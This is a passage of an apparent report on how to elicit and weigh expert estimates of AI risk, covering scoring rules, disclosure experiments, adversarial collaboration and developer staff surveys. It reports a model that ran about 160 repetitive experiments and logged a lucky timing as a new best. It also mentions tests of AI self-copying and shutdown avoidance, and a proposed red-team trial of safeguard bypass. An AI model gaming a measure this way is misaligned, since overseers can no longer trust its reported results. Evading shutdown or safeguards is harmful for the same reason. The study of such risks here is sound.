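Conditional probabilities make the problem worse, because an estimate can be scored only if its condition is met. In the five-node chain, the last estimate is the chance that damage exceeds $1 billion once a group has got its attack tool into the target. The starting estimates imply that a group gets that far in only 3% of years (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03). Payments for that node would therefore have to be 33 times as large to deter shading as well as a rule that always pays out. Even when a group does get that far, victims may hide the attack or disagree about whether AI helped. If humans went extinct, no one would be alive to receive a payment.

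The decision can also depend on the estimate. If a developer cancels a release because the experts report a high risk, nobody will find out how dangerous the AI model would have been, so an expert who exaggerated to stop the release faces no penalty. An expert who played down the risk to get the model released may be caught if something goes wrong. In this situation, a scoring rule deters low estimates more than high ones.

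### Rewarding honesty when nobody knows the answer

Peer-prediction methods are meant to avoid this problem by scoring experts against each other instead of against the outcome. In 2004 Dražen Prelec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed one called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many of the others will give each possible answer. An answer scores highly if it is more common than the group predicted.

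Suppose organisers ask 100 experts whether criminals could get past a certain safeguard within a month. Forty say yes, but the panel's average prediction was that 25% would. (Prelec uses a geometric average.) Each expert who said yes scores ln(0.40/0.25), or about 0.47, and each who said no scores ln(0.60/0.75), or about −0.22. Experts also get a separate score for how accurately they predicted the others' answers.

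The method works because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. An expert who believes the safeguard is weak will expect more people to share that view than an expert who believes it is strong would. Each therefore expects the rest of the panel to underestimate how common their own view is, so the honest answer has the best expected score. Prelec proved that this holds if everyone else is honest, the panel is large enough, and its members start from shared assumptions.

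Some evidence suggests that this method can get professionals to admit awkward facts. In 2012 Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec surveyed about 2,000 psychologists on questionable research practices. They told some of them that a donation to charity would depend on how truthful their answers were, as measured by this method. About 23% of that group admitted they had stopped collecting data early because they had the result they wanted, compared with about 16% of the others. The survey is a fairly close parallel to AI risk because nobody could check the answers. But the psychologists were reporting their own past behaviour, which they presumably remembered, rather than estimating an uncertain probability.

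The guarantee is weaker for an AI risk panel. SaferAI's panel had nine experts, and Prelec's proof requires many more, though later researchers have adapted the idea to small groups. Colleagues with the same stake could agree on an answer beforehand, which would break the assumption that everyone else is honest. An outside interest can also outweigh the reward, as it can with a scoring rule. And because the method compares opinions only with other opinions, it would not penalize an engineer for sincerely underestimating the risk from their own company's AI model.

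## Do disclosure and exclusion rules help?

Elicitation protocols do not remove most experts' stakes, so many organisations also ask experts to declare their interests, and some bar those with the strongest interests. Experiments suggest that declaring an interest can make advice worse. Disclosure helps most when experts can still give up the interest.

### Advice about jars of coins

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had students estimate the value of six jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew it held between $10 and $30. They gave written advice to estimators, who saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for accurate answers. Some advisers also earned more when their estimator was accurate. The others earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and in about half of these cases the estimator saw a note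 in large type under the advice disclosing this.

Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, gives the full results for 147 students. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| Average | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, no note | Adviser gains from high guesses, with note |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice given | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
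| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

The disclosure note roughly doubled the advisers' exaggeration, from $3.32 above their private estimates to $7.10. Estimators who saw the note discounted the advice by about $2.50 more than those who didn't, but the advice was $4 higher. Cain suggests that advisers may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, or felt freer to mislead someone who had been warned.

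The students tended to undervalue the jars, and the inflated advice happened to cancel this out, so the average guess of the estimators who saw the note was almost exactly right. Their individual guesses were still worse, because they were more spread out. A follow-up with 261 people used local houses, whose prices advisers could judge better. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with no conflict suggested about $204,000, those with an undisclosed conflict $236,000, and those with a disclosed conflict $255,000.

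Cain also describes an experiment on whether a warning reduces anchoring. In it, 112 students answered questions such as "What is the population of the United States?" after seeing a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some learned that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer high, or low. The warning had no detectable effect.

An expert on an AI risk panel could misstate an estimate for the same strategic reason. An AI company employee who believes a risk is 10%, and expects readers to double any figure from the company, has a reason to report 5%. A campaigner who also believes it is 10%, but expects readers to halve the figure, has a reason to report 20%.

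### Interests that people can give up

Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, first repeated the earlier result with a new task, estimating the number of filled dots in a grid that had 409. When advisers could not avoid the conflict of interest, disclosing it raised their average exaggeration from 29 dots to 92.

In a second experiment, 101 advisers chose how to earn their money. They could receive $5 if the person they advised made an accurate estimate, or $10 if that person's estimate was at least 100 dots too high. The share of advisers who took the conflicted $10 deal was 63% when the choice stayed secret and 33% when they had to disclose it. With disclosure, the average exaggeration fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of accurate estimates rose from 14% to 35%. In a third experiment, with 248 university alumni, 39% took the conflicted deal in secret and 16% did when disclosure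 was compulsory. When advisers could decide whether to disclose, 23% took it, though the person they advised would learn if they had chosen not to disclose.

In the experiment with 101 advisers, those who turned down the conflict of interest earned less on average, and most gave an ethical reason for refusing, so money doesn't seem to explain their choice.

Disclosure rules are likely to help more with outside experts whose ties are recent and optional than with the people who have the largest stakes. Before joining an AI panel, an academic could turn down a consulting contract with a developer, and an evaluator could sell shares. But a developer's engineer can't give up a career for one panel, and a campaigner can't undo years of public argument.

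### How listeners respond

Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes experiments in which advisers gained if the person they advised chose the worse of two lotteries. Without disclosure, 52% of people followed the bad advice. When the adviser disclosed the interest, 81% did, although they trusted the advice less. They felt awkward about denying the adviser a reward. In a later experiment, 84% complied when the adviser disclosed the interest, compared with 52% when a third party disclosed it.

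Listeners may also take a declared bias as a sign of expertise. In recordings of more than 250 consultations about prostate cancer, some surgeons told patients that surgeons are biased towards surgery. Of their patients, 71% later chose surgery, compared with 26% of other surgeons' patients. The surgeons who disclosed this bias may have differed in other ways, but in a randomised experiment with videos of an actor, the disclosure raised the share choosing surgery from 65% to 74%. An engineer who tells a panel "I built this safeguard, so I'm biased" might gain influence in the same way.

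Some laboratory studies are more favourable to disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best when an experiment makes it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, gave advisers in a coin-jar experiment a reputation to protect and concluded that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

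A modeller is better placed than the listeners in these experiments because they can compare several experts' written reasons. The experiments still suggest two simple precautions. Organisers can circulate the declarations of interest, so that no expert has to personally disclose a conflict to the group, and they can collect final estimates in private, as the IDEA protocol already requires.

### What scientific bodies require

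The European Food Safety Authority, which advises the European Union on risks in food, does not let people serve as experts if they work for the food industry or a non-governmental organisation, or have investments linked to affected businesses (EFSA, 2024). Many other interests disqualify a person for two years after they end. An AI panel with the same rule would exclude campaigners as well as company staff.

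EFSA's rules (2025) require experts to declare their interests from the past five years, including unpaid roles, research funding and patents. A consultancy that brings in more than 25% of someone's annual earnings counts as employment. The rules also allow for "hearing experts", who contribute information but take no part in decisions. That role, which resembles that of resource experts in earthquake studies, could suit an AI developer's engineers.

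The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors assess climate research for governments, has a softer policy, adopted in 2011, that separates conflicts of interest from strongly held views. It defines a conflict as an interest that could significantly impair someone's objectivity or give a person or organisation an unfair advantage. The IPCC handles strong views by choosing author teams with different perspectives. In exceptional cases it can keep an author who has a conflict, if the author's contribution is unique and the IPCC can manage the conflict. The experiments with lawyers suggest that arguing for a side can bias people even when they gain nothing from it, so an AI panel should probably record its members' strong views as well as their conflicts.

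Rules for international AI assessments are newer and looser. The front pages of the International AI Safety Report (2026) list the affiliations of its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, including LawZero, an AI safety non-profit he founded. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated the report's advisory panel, which gives only technical feedback. The British government's summary of the procedures, *International AI Safety Report: expert advisory panel and principles and procedures* (2024), promises openness and allows members to record dissent, but has no rule on conflicts of interest.

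In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI with 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. The founding resolution calls for them to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts, and allows no more than two members from the same country or organisation. That cap limits the influence of any one company without excluding its staff.

### What AI elicitations record

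Published AI elicitations include little information about participants' stakes. Of the 272 experts in the MIT Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 227 gave their type of organisation, and nine of those worked for frontier AI companies. The study does not split its results by employer, and its methods section does not mention payment. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed its design, and two of the contributing authors work there. The core researchers declare no competing interests and say the bank did not influence the results.

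According to the study, collecting answers anonymously and reporting them in aggregate limits the effect of commercial or policy interests that some panellists may have. Anonymity may make people more candid, but aggregation doesn't remove a shared bias and makes it harder for readers to detect.

Company staff can't have moved these results much. On average, the panel gave a 21.5% chance that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe, such as a million deaths, within five years. If company staff made up 4% of those who answered and all said 5%, removing them would raise the average only to about 22.2%. Safety researchers and campaigners could have had a larger effect, but the study's categories don't identify them, since they could be in "university", "other research organization" or "other organization".

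The summary of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* lists its 46 experts' fields, degrees and where the institute recruited them, but not their funding, payment or conflicts of interest. Such interests could bias estimates up or down, since biosecurity researchers may gain funding and influence if the risk looks high, while laboratory biologists might face new restrictions. About 11 of the experts worked only in biosecurity and 8 only in laboratory biology, so the institute could compare the two groups.

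In SaferAI's cyber study, Murray and colleagues list their employers, including the technology company Cisco and the security firms Irregular and Flare. Companies that sell security products can benefit from high estimates of cyber risk. The study's nine human experts are too few to compare groups reliably, but the simulation keeps each expert's estimates together, so SaferAI could calculate a total for any group without interviewing anyone again.

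### What exclusion costs

Excluding everyone with a stake can remove the people who know most, including the developer's own staff. Companies have their own reasons to make this argument. Citeline's *EMA’s Conflict Of Interest Rules Must Not Limit Access To Experts* reports a similar warning from a federation that represents drug companies about the European Medicines Agency's rules.

A simple calculation shows when the warning is right. Suppose four outsiders estimate the chance that criminals get past a safeguard. They share no bias, but they know little about the safeguard, so each is typically off by 12 percentage points and their average by 6. Five of the developer's engineers know the safeguard well, so their estimates scatter by only 3 points, but around a figure 4 points too low. Their average is typically off by 4.2 points. The average of all nine is typically off by about 3.6 points,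 so excluding the engineers would increase the typical error from about 3.6 points to 6.

If the engineers' shared bias were 10 points instead of 4, the average of all nine would be off by about 6.2 points, and the panel would be slightly more accurate without them. The same arithmetic applies to safety researchers who know a great deal about attacks but tend to overestimate risk. Nobody has measured either group's bias on questions like these, so an organiser can't tell in advance whether excluding them would help.

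### Publishing results by stake

Organisers can keep every expert instead of excluding those with conflicts of interest, publish each group's estimates for every node in the risk model, and run the model separately on each group's estimates. Readers can then see whether the disputed estimates affect the decision.

As an example, suppose a panel uses the five-node chain to estimate the yearly risk of a billion-dollar attack, and a developer has promised not to release an AI model if that risk is above 0.5%. Three panellists work for the developer, three are safety researchers whose grants depend on concern about AI, and three have neither stake. For simplicity, the members of each group agree with one another.

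| Node | Developer's staff | Neither stake | Safety researchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A capable group tries to use the AI model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The group gets past the safeguards | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| The AI model's help yields a working attack tool | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| The group gets the tool into its target | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The damage exceeds $1 billion | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Yearly risk** | **0.3%** | **0.6%** | **1.0%** |

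The average for the whole panel is 0.63%, so the developer must wait. Excluding the safety researchers lowers the average to 0.45%, and the release goes ahead, while excluding the developer's staff raises it to 0.8%. A reader who saw only the 0.63% would not know that the decision depended on who was on the panel.

The table also shows that the staff and the people with neither stake disagree only about the safeguards, so that is where to look for more evidence. If the other estimates in the middle column are right, the risk exceeds 0.5% when the chance of getting past the safeguards is above one in three. The developer could learn more about that chance by paying outsiders to attack the safeguards.

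Now suppose the company wants to release a much weaker AI model. The staff and the people with neither stake put the chance of a working attack tool at 0.03, and the safety researchers put it at 0.08. With everything else unchanged, the three totals are 0.03%, 0.06% and 0.2%. The highest is nearly seven times the lowest, up from just over three times before, but all three are well below the limit, so the release can go ahead without anyone settling who is biased.

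A gap between groups' estimates could come from selection or different information as well as bias, and groups that agree could all be wrong. Organisers should define the groups before they see any estimates, so that they can't choose a split that favours their own view. They should also avoid seating panellists by group or asking them to speak for their group, which might turn them into advocates. On a small panel, results for a group of one or two would reveal individual answers, so organisers may have to merge groups.

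### What a disclosure form should ask

EFSA's categories are a good starting point, but they focus on jobs, money and formal ties. None of them asks what an expert has already said in public. A form for an AI risk panel should ask for:

- jobs, consultancies and unpaid roles in the past five years with developers, their competitors, security firms, evaluators, campaign groups, funders or governments, and any job the expert is seeking with one
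- shares, options and pledged donations, including those of close family, with rough values and the dates when the owner can sell
- grants, computing power and access to unreleased AI models, with the name of the provider and the share of the research budget that each represents
- any part in building, testing or attacking the AI model or its safeguards
- agreements that limit what the expert may say about a company
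- earlier public estimates of this risk or related ones, with dates and exact wording
- policy positions, including open letters, testimony, campaigns and political donations on AI
- payment for taking part in the panel, and who provides it
- whether a high or a low answer would help the expert, and how

If experts disclose their earlier estimates, organisers can compare them with the private answers. Someone who has published 1% and privately says 8% may have new evidence, or may feel freer to be candid. Organisers can also use disclosed policy positions to balance the panel and define the groups, but excluding people for their positions would leave few experts who had thought hard about the subject.

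Organisers can't rely on experts to remember or admit every conflict of interest. Under its earlier rules, EFSA checked a sample of declarations twice a year, and a panel on AI risk could check employment records and public statements in the same way. Sending the disclosure form with the invitation would also help, because experts would still have time to turn down a contract or sell their shares.

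## Can adversarial collaboration between AI risk optimists and pessimists help?

Disclosure can show that experts with different stakes give different estimates, but not whose estimates are closer to the truth. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a joint study and agree in advance on what evidence would count for each side. The two main trials on AI risk barely changed either side's views, but they clarified what the two sides disagree about.

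### Terms fixed in advance

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted adversarial collaboration as an alternative to the usual exchange in journals, where one researcher attacks another's paper and the other replies. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) quotes him writing in 2003 that it would bring research closer to "the ideal of science as a cumulative social product". He also used it in studies of regret and of how people weigh losses against gains.

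In an adversarial collaboration, the two sides agree before collecting data on the claim in dispute, how to test it and which results would move each side towards the other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) adds that each side should show it can describe the other's view fairly. A neutral arbiter often enforces the terms. Past participants also recommend recording everyone's predictions and promising to publish whatever the result.

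These terms could restrain motivated reasoning because people look harder for faults in a study when its results contradict their views, as Mahoney's reviewers did. An expert who approved the method beforehand has fewer excuses for rejecting the result.

Even in adversarial collaborations, people seldom concede. Isch and colleagues questioned 29 scholars from 13 such projects, mostly in psychology and economics. About 34% said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and the rest said it was complicated. None said the results fitted their opponent's view better than their own, and five complained their opponent hadn't moved enough. Even so, 27 of the 29 said they would do it again. All 29 came from projects that had finished or nearly finished, so the survey probably makes the method look better than it is.

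Most of those scholars could run an experiment. The organisers of the AI trials had people argue and forecast instead, because no experiment can show whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

### The Persuasion Tournament

Ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly because forecasters learn slowly whether they were right and good short-term proxies are hard to find (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*). The Forecasting Research Institute tried a different design in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and discussion, with incentives to forecast accurately and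 to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

The median AI expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and the median superforecaster put it at 2.13%. For extinction, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The experts were more worried than the superforecasters about every potential cause of extinction, but the gap was much wider for AI. After four months of argument, neither group had changed the other's views much.

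The groups also differed in their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good and whose donors support much of the work on AI safety. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meet-up, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Such ties could go with high estimates because people already worried about AI are drawn to the movement, because people in it learn more about the risks, or because they have a motive to see the risks as high. But attending a meet-up is a weak tie, and the 42% covers experts on every subject in the tournament, not only AI.

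Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, favour an explanation close to motivated reasoning. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on questions about the distant future, where they were unlikely to be embarrassed by the outcome. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI gave especially extreme long-run forecasts, but not short-run ones. Those people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

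This evidence fits other explanations too. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it far exceeds human abilities would also give ordinary short-term forecasts and extreme long-term ones. People commonly overestimate how many others share their opinions, even when they have nothing at stake. The sceptics were also just as unlikely to be embarrassed by their forecasts for 2100.

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) covers 38 of the shorter-range questions that have resolved and finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so than experts. For example, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad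 in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025. A compromise forecast of 2032 would still have been seven years late.

### Eight weeks of argument

Critics of the tournament suspected that participants had argued too little, or that few of the experts could make a good case for AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 with a smaller, more intensive project. They recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and explained their reasons well. They also recruited eleven "concerned" participants, AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, whom they expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of the concerned participants.

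The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group 31. Participants debated on an online forum and held a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator. On these calls, each had to summarise the other's views. The organisers also gave the sceptics a reading list on AI risk and arranged three sessions where they could question specialists. The organisers describe no similar programme to teach the concerned group the sceptical case. The project was therefore a better test of whether arguments for AI risk persuade sceptics than of whether sceptical arguments persuade people concerned about AI risk.

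Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Estimate | Concerned, start | Concerned, end | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 25% | 20% | 0.10% | 0.12% |
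| Mean | 28.4% | 23.8% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Lowest | 4% | 2.4% | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% |
| Highest | 65% | 55% | 3% | 2% |

The concerned group's median estimate began 250 times as high as the sceptics' and ended about 170 times as high. The debate contributed little even to that small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them gave the same reason, that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4 that spring. Only one cited a better understanding of an argument about how often other species died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them. Rosenberg and colleagues had no comparison group that made estimates over the same two months without the debate, so they could not measure how much the debate contributed.

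Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because by the end each side could list most of the other's best arguments. The sceptics did omit the concerned group's leading argument, that humanity survives only if many things go right. Their own leading argument was that extinction happens only if many things go wrong.

Anyone who builds a risk model has to choose whether extinction or survival requires a chain of steps. With five steps that each have a 50% chance, the probability of extinction is about 3% if extinction requires all of them and about 97% if survival does. Skewing each step's probability by 20% changes the result far less than this choice does.

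The two sides also agreed on more than the table suggests. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a median 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. They differed greatly on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this in 2045 and the median sceptic in 2450.

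### The questions that might move each side

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants to find cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates. They collected about 250 ideas, turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and used a more careful process for four, which took about an hour each. For every question, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and the risk of catastrophe if the answer was "yes". Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated the risk that each person's answers implied if the answer was "no".

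The table gives median answers to four questions about what would happen by 2030. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not be consistent with one another.

| Question | Group | Chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32% |
| | Sceptics | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
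| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | Concerned | 30% | 28% | 17% |
| | Sceptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 23% |
| | Sceptics | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | Concerned | 11.5% | 40% | 19% |
| | Sceptics | 2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Of the questions that resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If the alignment researchers became less worried, the concerned group would too, but the median sceptic's view would not change.

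The question about AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown did most to bring the sides together. It depended on tests by METR, an organisation that checks AI models for dangerous abilities, or by a similar group. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect with a typical pair of participants, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, from the concerned group, put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If the evaluators found the abilities, the gap would grow to 30.3 points, because Yael would become much more worried. If they didn't, it would shrink to 19.2 points. Blake gave a 15% chance that they would, Yael gave 31.5%, and the researchers' method of combining the two gives about 22%. The expected gap is then

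0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

The best question the project found would therefore remove only about 5% of the disagreement. The gap shrinks on average only to the extent that Yael overestimates the chance of a "yes". With Yael's own forecast of 31.5% in the formula, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because people with consistent beliefs can't expect new evidence to move them in a particular direction.

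Participants never said how they would respond to several surprises at once, so several together could close more of the gap than their answers to any single question suggest. Much of the disagreement may also concern the seventy years between 2030 and 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to broader outlooks. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often driven others to extinction.

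### From forecasts to common ground

In November 2025 the magazine Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a statement by Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues. Its authors had written two of that year's most widely read essays on AI. *AI 2027* describes a rapid rise to superintelligence, while *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did. Two of the five authors had attended a two-day workshop in July with the researcher Nicholas Carlini, where they looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Carlini brought the group together and wrote the statement's first draft.

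The statement lists eleven points of agreement. For instance, all five authors thought that most existing benchmarks would soon stop being a challenge, that nobody had solved the problem of aligning AI with human values, and that AI should not control critical systems. They also supported independent audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers. They still disagreed "wildly" about the long run and promised to develop measures that would show which future was becoming more likely.

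Their agreement is useful for policy because it identifies measures that both camps support. But the authors didn't estimate the risk of catastrophe or say what evidence would change their minds, so this was more a negotiation over shared ground than an adversarial collaboration in Kahneman's sense. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, by the same authors as *AI as Normal Technology*, had also warned that it is hard to understand one worldview when committed to another.

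*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, by Predd, Baker and colleagues, published by the research organisation RAND in March 2026, proposes a way to make polarised debates about advanced AI more productive but does not test it. Psychologists have since tested a version of adversarial collaboration that might suit AI risk. For *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues studied a dispute about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. They used language models to extract the competing claims and draft experiments, which the researchers then refined. When the two camps saw the results, their confidence in the main hypotheses converged. Mellers and colleagues didn't compare this with a collaboration run without AI, so the convergence may have come from having a decisive experiment rather than from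 the use of AI.

### What the method does about motive

Two honest people who start from very different assumptions can share all their evidence and still disagree, so the failure to converge doesn't prove that stakes distorted anyone's estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues mention motivated reasoning only as one possibility.

The optimists and pessimists came close to agreeing about the next thousand years but stayed far apart on this century. Motivational bias would produce this pattern, since forecasts about this century affect people's grants and reputations, while forecasts about the next thousand years hardly do. But the pattern would also appear if the groups simply expected powerful AI to arrive at different times, which they do.

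One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that the two sides' motives were unequal, because safety researchers, if right, are among the most important people in history, while superforecasters would lose little by raising their risk estimates from 0.1% to 2%. This argument has some merit, but superforecasters have a stake too. Their reputation depends on not being swayed by dramatic stories, and a sceptic who changed their mind might look gullible to the others.

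Recording forecasts should discourage exaggeration, since most of the project's questions resolve by 2030. However, Rosenberg and colleagues published participants' comments under aliases, so a bad forecast would embarrass the forecaster mainly in private. Publishing names would make errors more embarrassing, but it would also show each camp which of its members had moved toward the other side. A safety researcher who lowered their risk estimate from 25% to 2% might worry as much about colleagues' reactions as about accuracy.

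Participants were interested in whether their peers would change their minds, which might reflect that fear. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people trust their peers to notice important evidence. Organisers could test this by telling a random half of participants that their own camp will see their final estimates, and the other half that nobody will. If the second half moved further towards the other side, loyalty to their camp probably held the first half back.

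Agreement can also mislead, because after eight weeks of calls someone may concede just to finish, particularly if the other side has more time or stamina. One participant in the earlier tournament noticed that people commented less as it went on. Organisers can guard against this by collecting private estimates at fixed dates and asking for the reason behind every change. If a participant changes their estimate in the last week and can't name a new argument or fact, the reason may be fatigue.

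### A trial on one disputed node

Adversarial collaboration should work better on a single node in a risk model than on the probability of extinction by 2100, because the two sides can often test a node. In the earlier example of a panel whose results were broken down by stake, the developer's staff gave criminals a 20% chance of getting past an AI model's safeguards, and the safety researchers gave them 50%. The decision to release the model depended on whether the chance was above one in three.

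The two sides would first agree on a question, such as "If five experienced hackers with $20,000 and no inside help spend 30 days on this version of the AI model, will they get it to complete at least eight of ten listed tasks it is supposed to refuse?" They would treat whether the model's help would produce a working attack as a separate question. An arbiter whom both sides trust would hold the list of tasks.

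Each side would then write the best case for the other's estimate and list the weaknesses in its own, an exercise that narrowed the gap between litigants in a study by Babcock and colleagues. After that, everyone would give the arbiter a private estimate.

To gather evidence, the arbiter could hire 20 outside teams that fit the description. Before any team started, the sides would have to settle the likely objections: whether hired testers are as skilled and persistent as real criminals, whether teams may use tricks that others have published, and whether one trick that works for all 20 teams counts as 20 successes or one. People who didn't know either side's estimates would judge whether each team had succeeded.

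Both sides would also commit to how far the results should move them. A simple way is for each expert to say how many test results their existing opinion is worth. If that number is w, the expert's old estimate is p, and s of n teams succeed, the new estimate is

(w × p + s) ÷ (w + n)

This formula treats the opinion as if it came from w earlier tests. Suppose that everyone on both sides chooses a weight of 10.

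| Teams that succeed, out of 20 | Developer's staff | Safety researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 20% | 30% |
| 7 | 30% | 40% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% |

The gap between the two sides' estimates falls from 30 percentage points to 10 whatever the result. If four teams succeed, both estimates are below the limit of one in three and the release can go ahead. If ten succeed, both are above it and the developer must wait. If seven succeed, one estimate is above the limit and the other is below it, and the two sides could hire more teams.

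The weights may also show who is unwilling to change their estimate. An engineer who claims that their opinion is worth 200 tests would raise their estimate only from 20% to 23% after ten teams had succeeded. They might have a good reason for such confidence, such as hundreds of earlier tests, but they would have to give it before seeing the results, as would a safety researcher who chose the same weight.

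People could still reject the result, but they would have to do so in writing and contradict a rule they had chosen themselves. A modeller could then use the rule's figure instead of the one they prefer. Hiring 20 teams for a month would be expensive, so the organisers should first check that the node could change the decision.

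## Can a developer's staff estimate the risk of their own models?

Testing a disputed node in a risk model can take months, and a developer may want to release its AI model sooner. It can instead ask the staff who built the AI, who can estimate some of the numbers better than anyone else. But the best-documented attempt, a series of surveys at Anthropic, shows how a developer can get a reassuring answer even if everyone says what they believe.

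### What staff know and what they could lose

In its surveys, Anthropic asked whether an AI model could do the work of an AI researcher. Developers watch for this because AI that speeds up its own development could produce dangerous systems faster than anyone can prepare for them. Tests used to show clearly that models could not do this work. But when Anthropic assessed its model Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it scored at or near the top on most tasks in one internal set of research problems. On another set it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 that the designer had chosen to represent an entry-level researcher.

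Staff who use a model every day can see weaknesses that such tests miss. Anthropic describes a session in which an employee asked Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model from April 2026, to make code run faster. After finishing the real work, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code, and recorded one lucky timing as a new best. This would have counted as progress on a test that measured only the best time. Outsiders with a few weeks' access might never have seen this behavior.

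The case against asking staff is that their employer's plans, and often their own wealth, depend on the answer. A "yes" from staff about Opus 4.6 could have moved the model into a stricter safety category, which would have burdened the whole company. In Murrie and colleagues' experiment, forensic psychologists gave different scores merely because they thought they were working for one side, and Anthropic's staff actually work for the company whose model they are judging.

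Someone who helped build a model may overrate its abilities out of pride. Others may underrate them because few people enjoy saying that a machine could replace them or a junior colleague. These motives could differ from person to person and partly cancel out, whereas everyone on the staff shares an interest in the company's success.

### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low". Most of the company's tests were no longer informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 had more than a 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting software. To make the group more representative, Anthropic included people from general research channels and infrastructure roles.

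The company reported that none of the 16 staff members believed the model met the threshold. Staff said the model could not manage ambiguous week-long tasks and lacked enough information about the organisation to set priorities. An outsider would have had trouble making these useful observations.

The evaluator METR saw the survey's questions and a summary of how Anthropic had followed up the answers. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) criticises the answer options most. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people would all have ticked that box whether they each believed the chance was 40% or 1%. Using 40% instead of 1% for a node in a risk model makes the total 40 times as high, so the survey could not show that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people write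 in any percentage.

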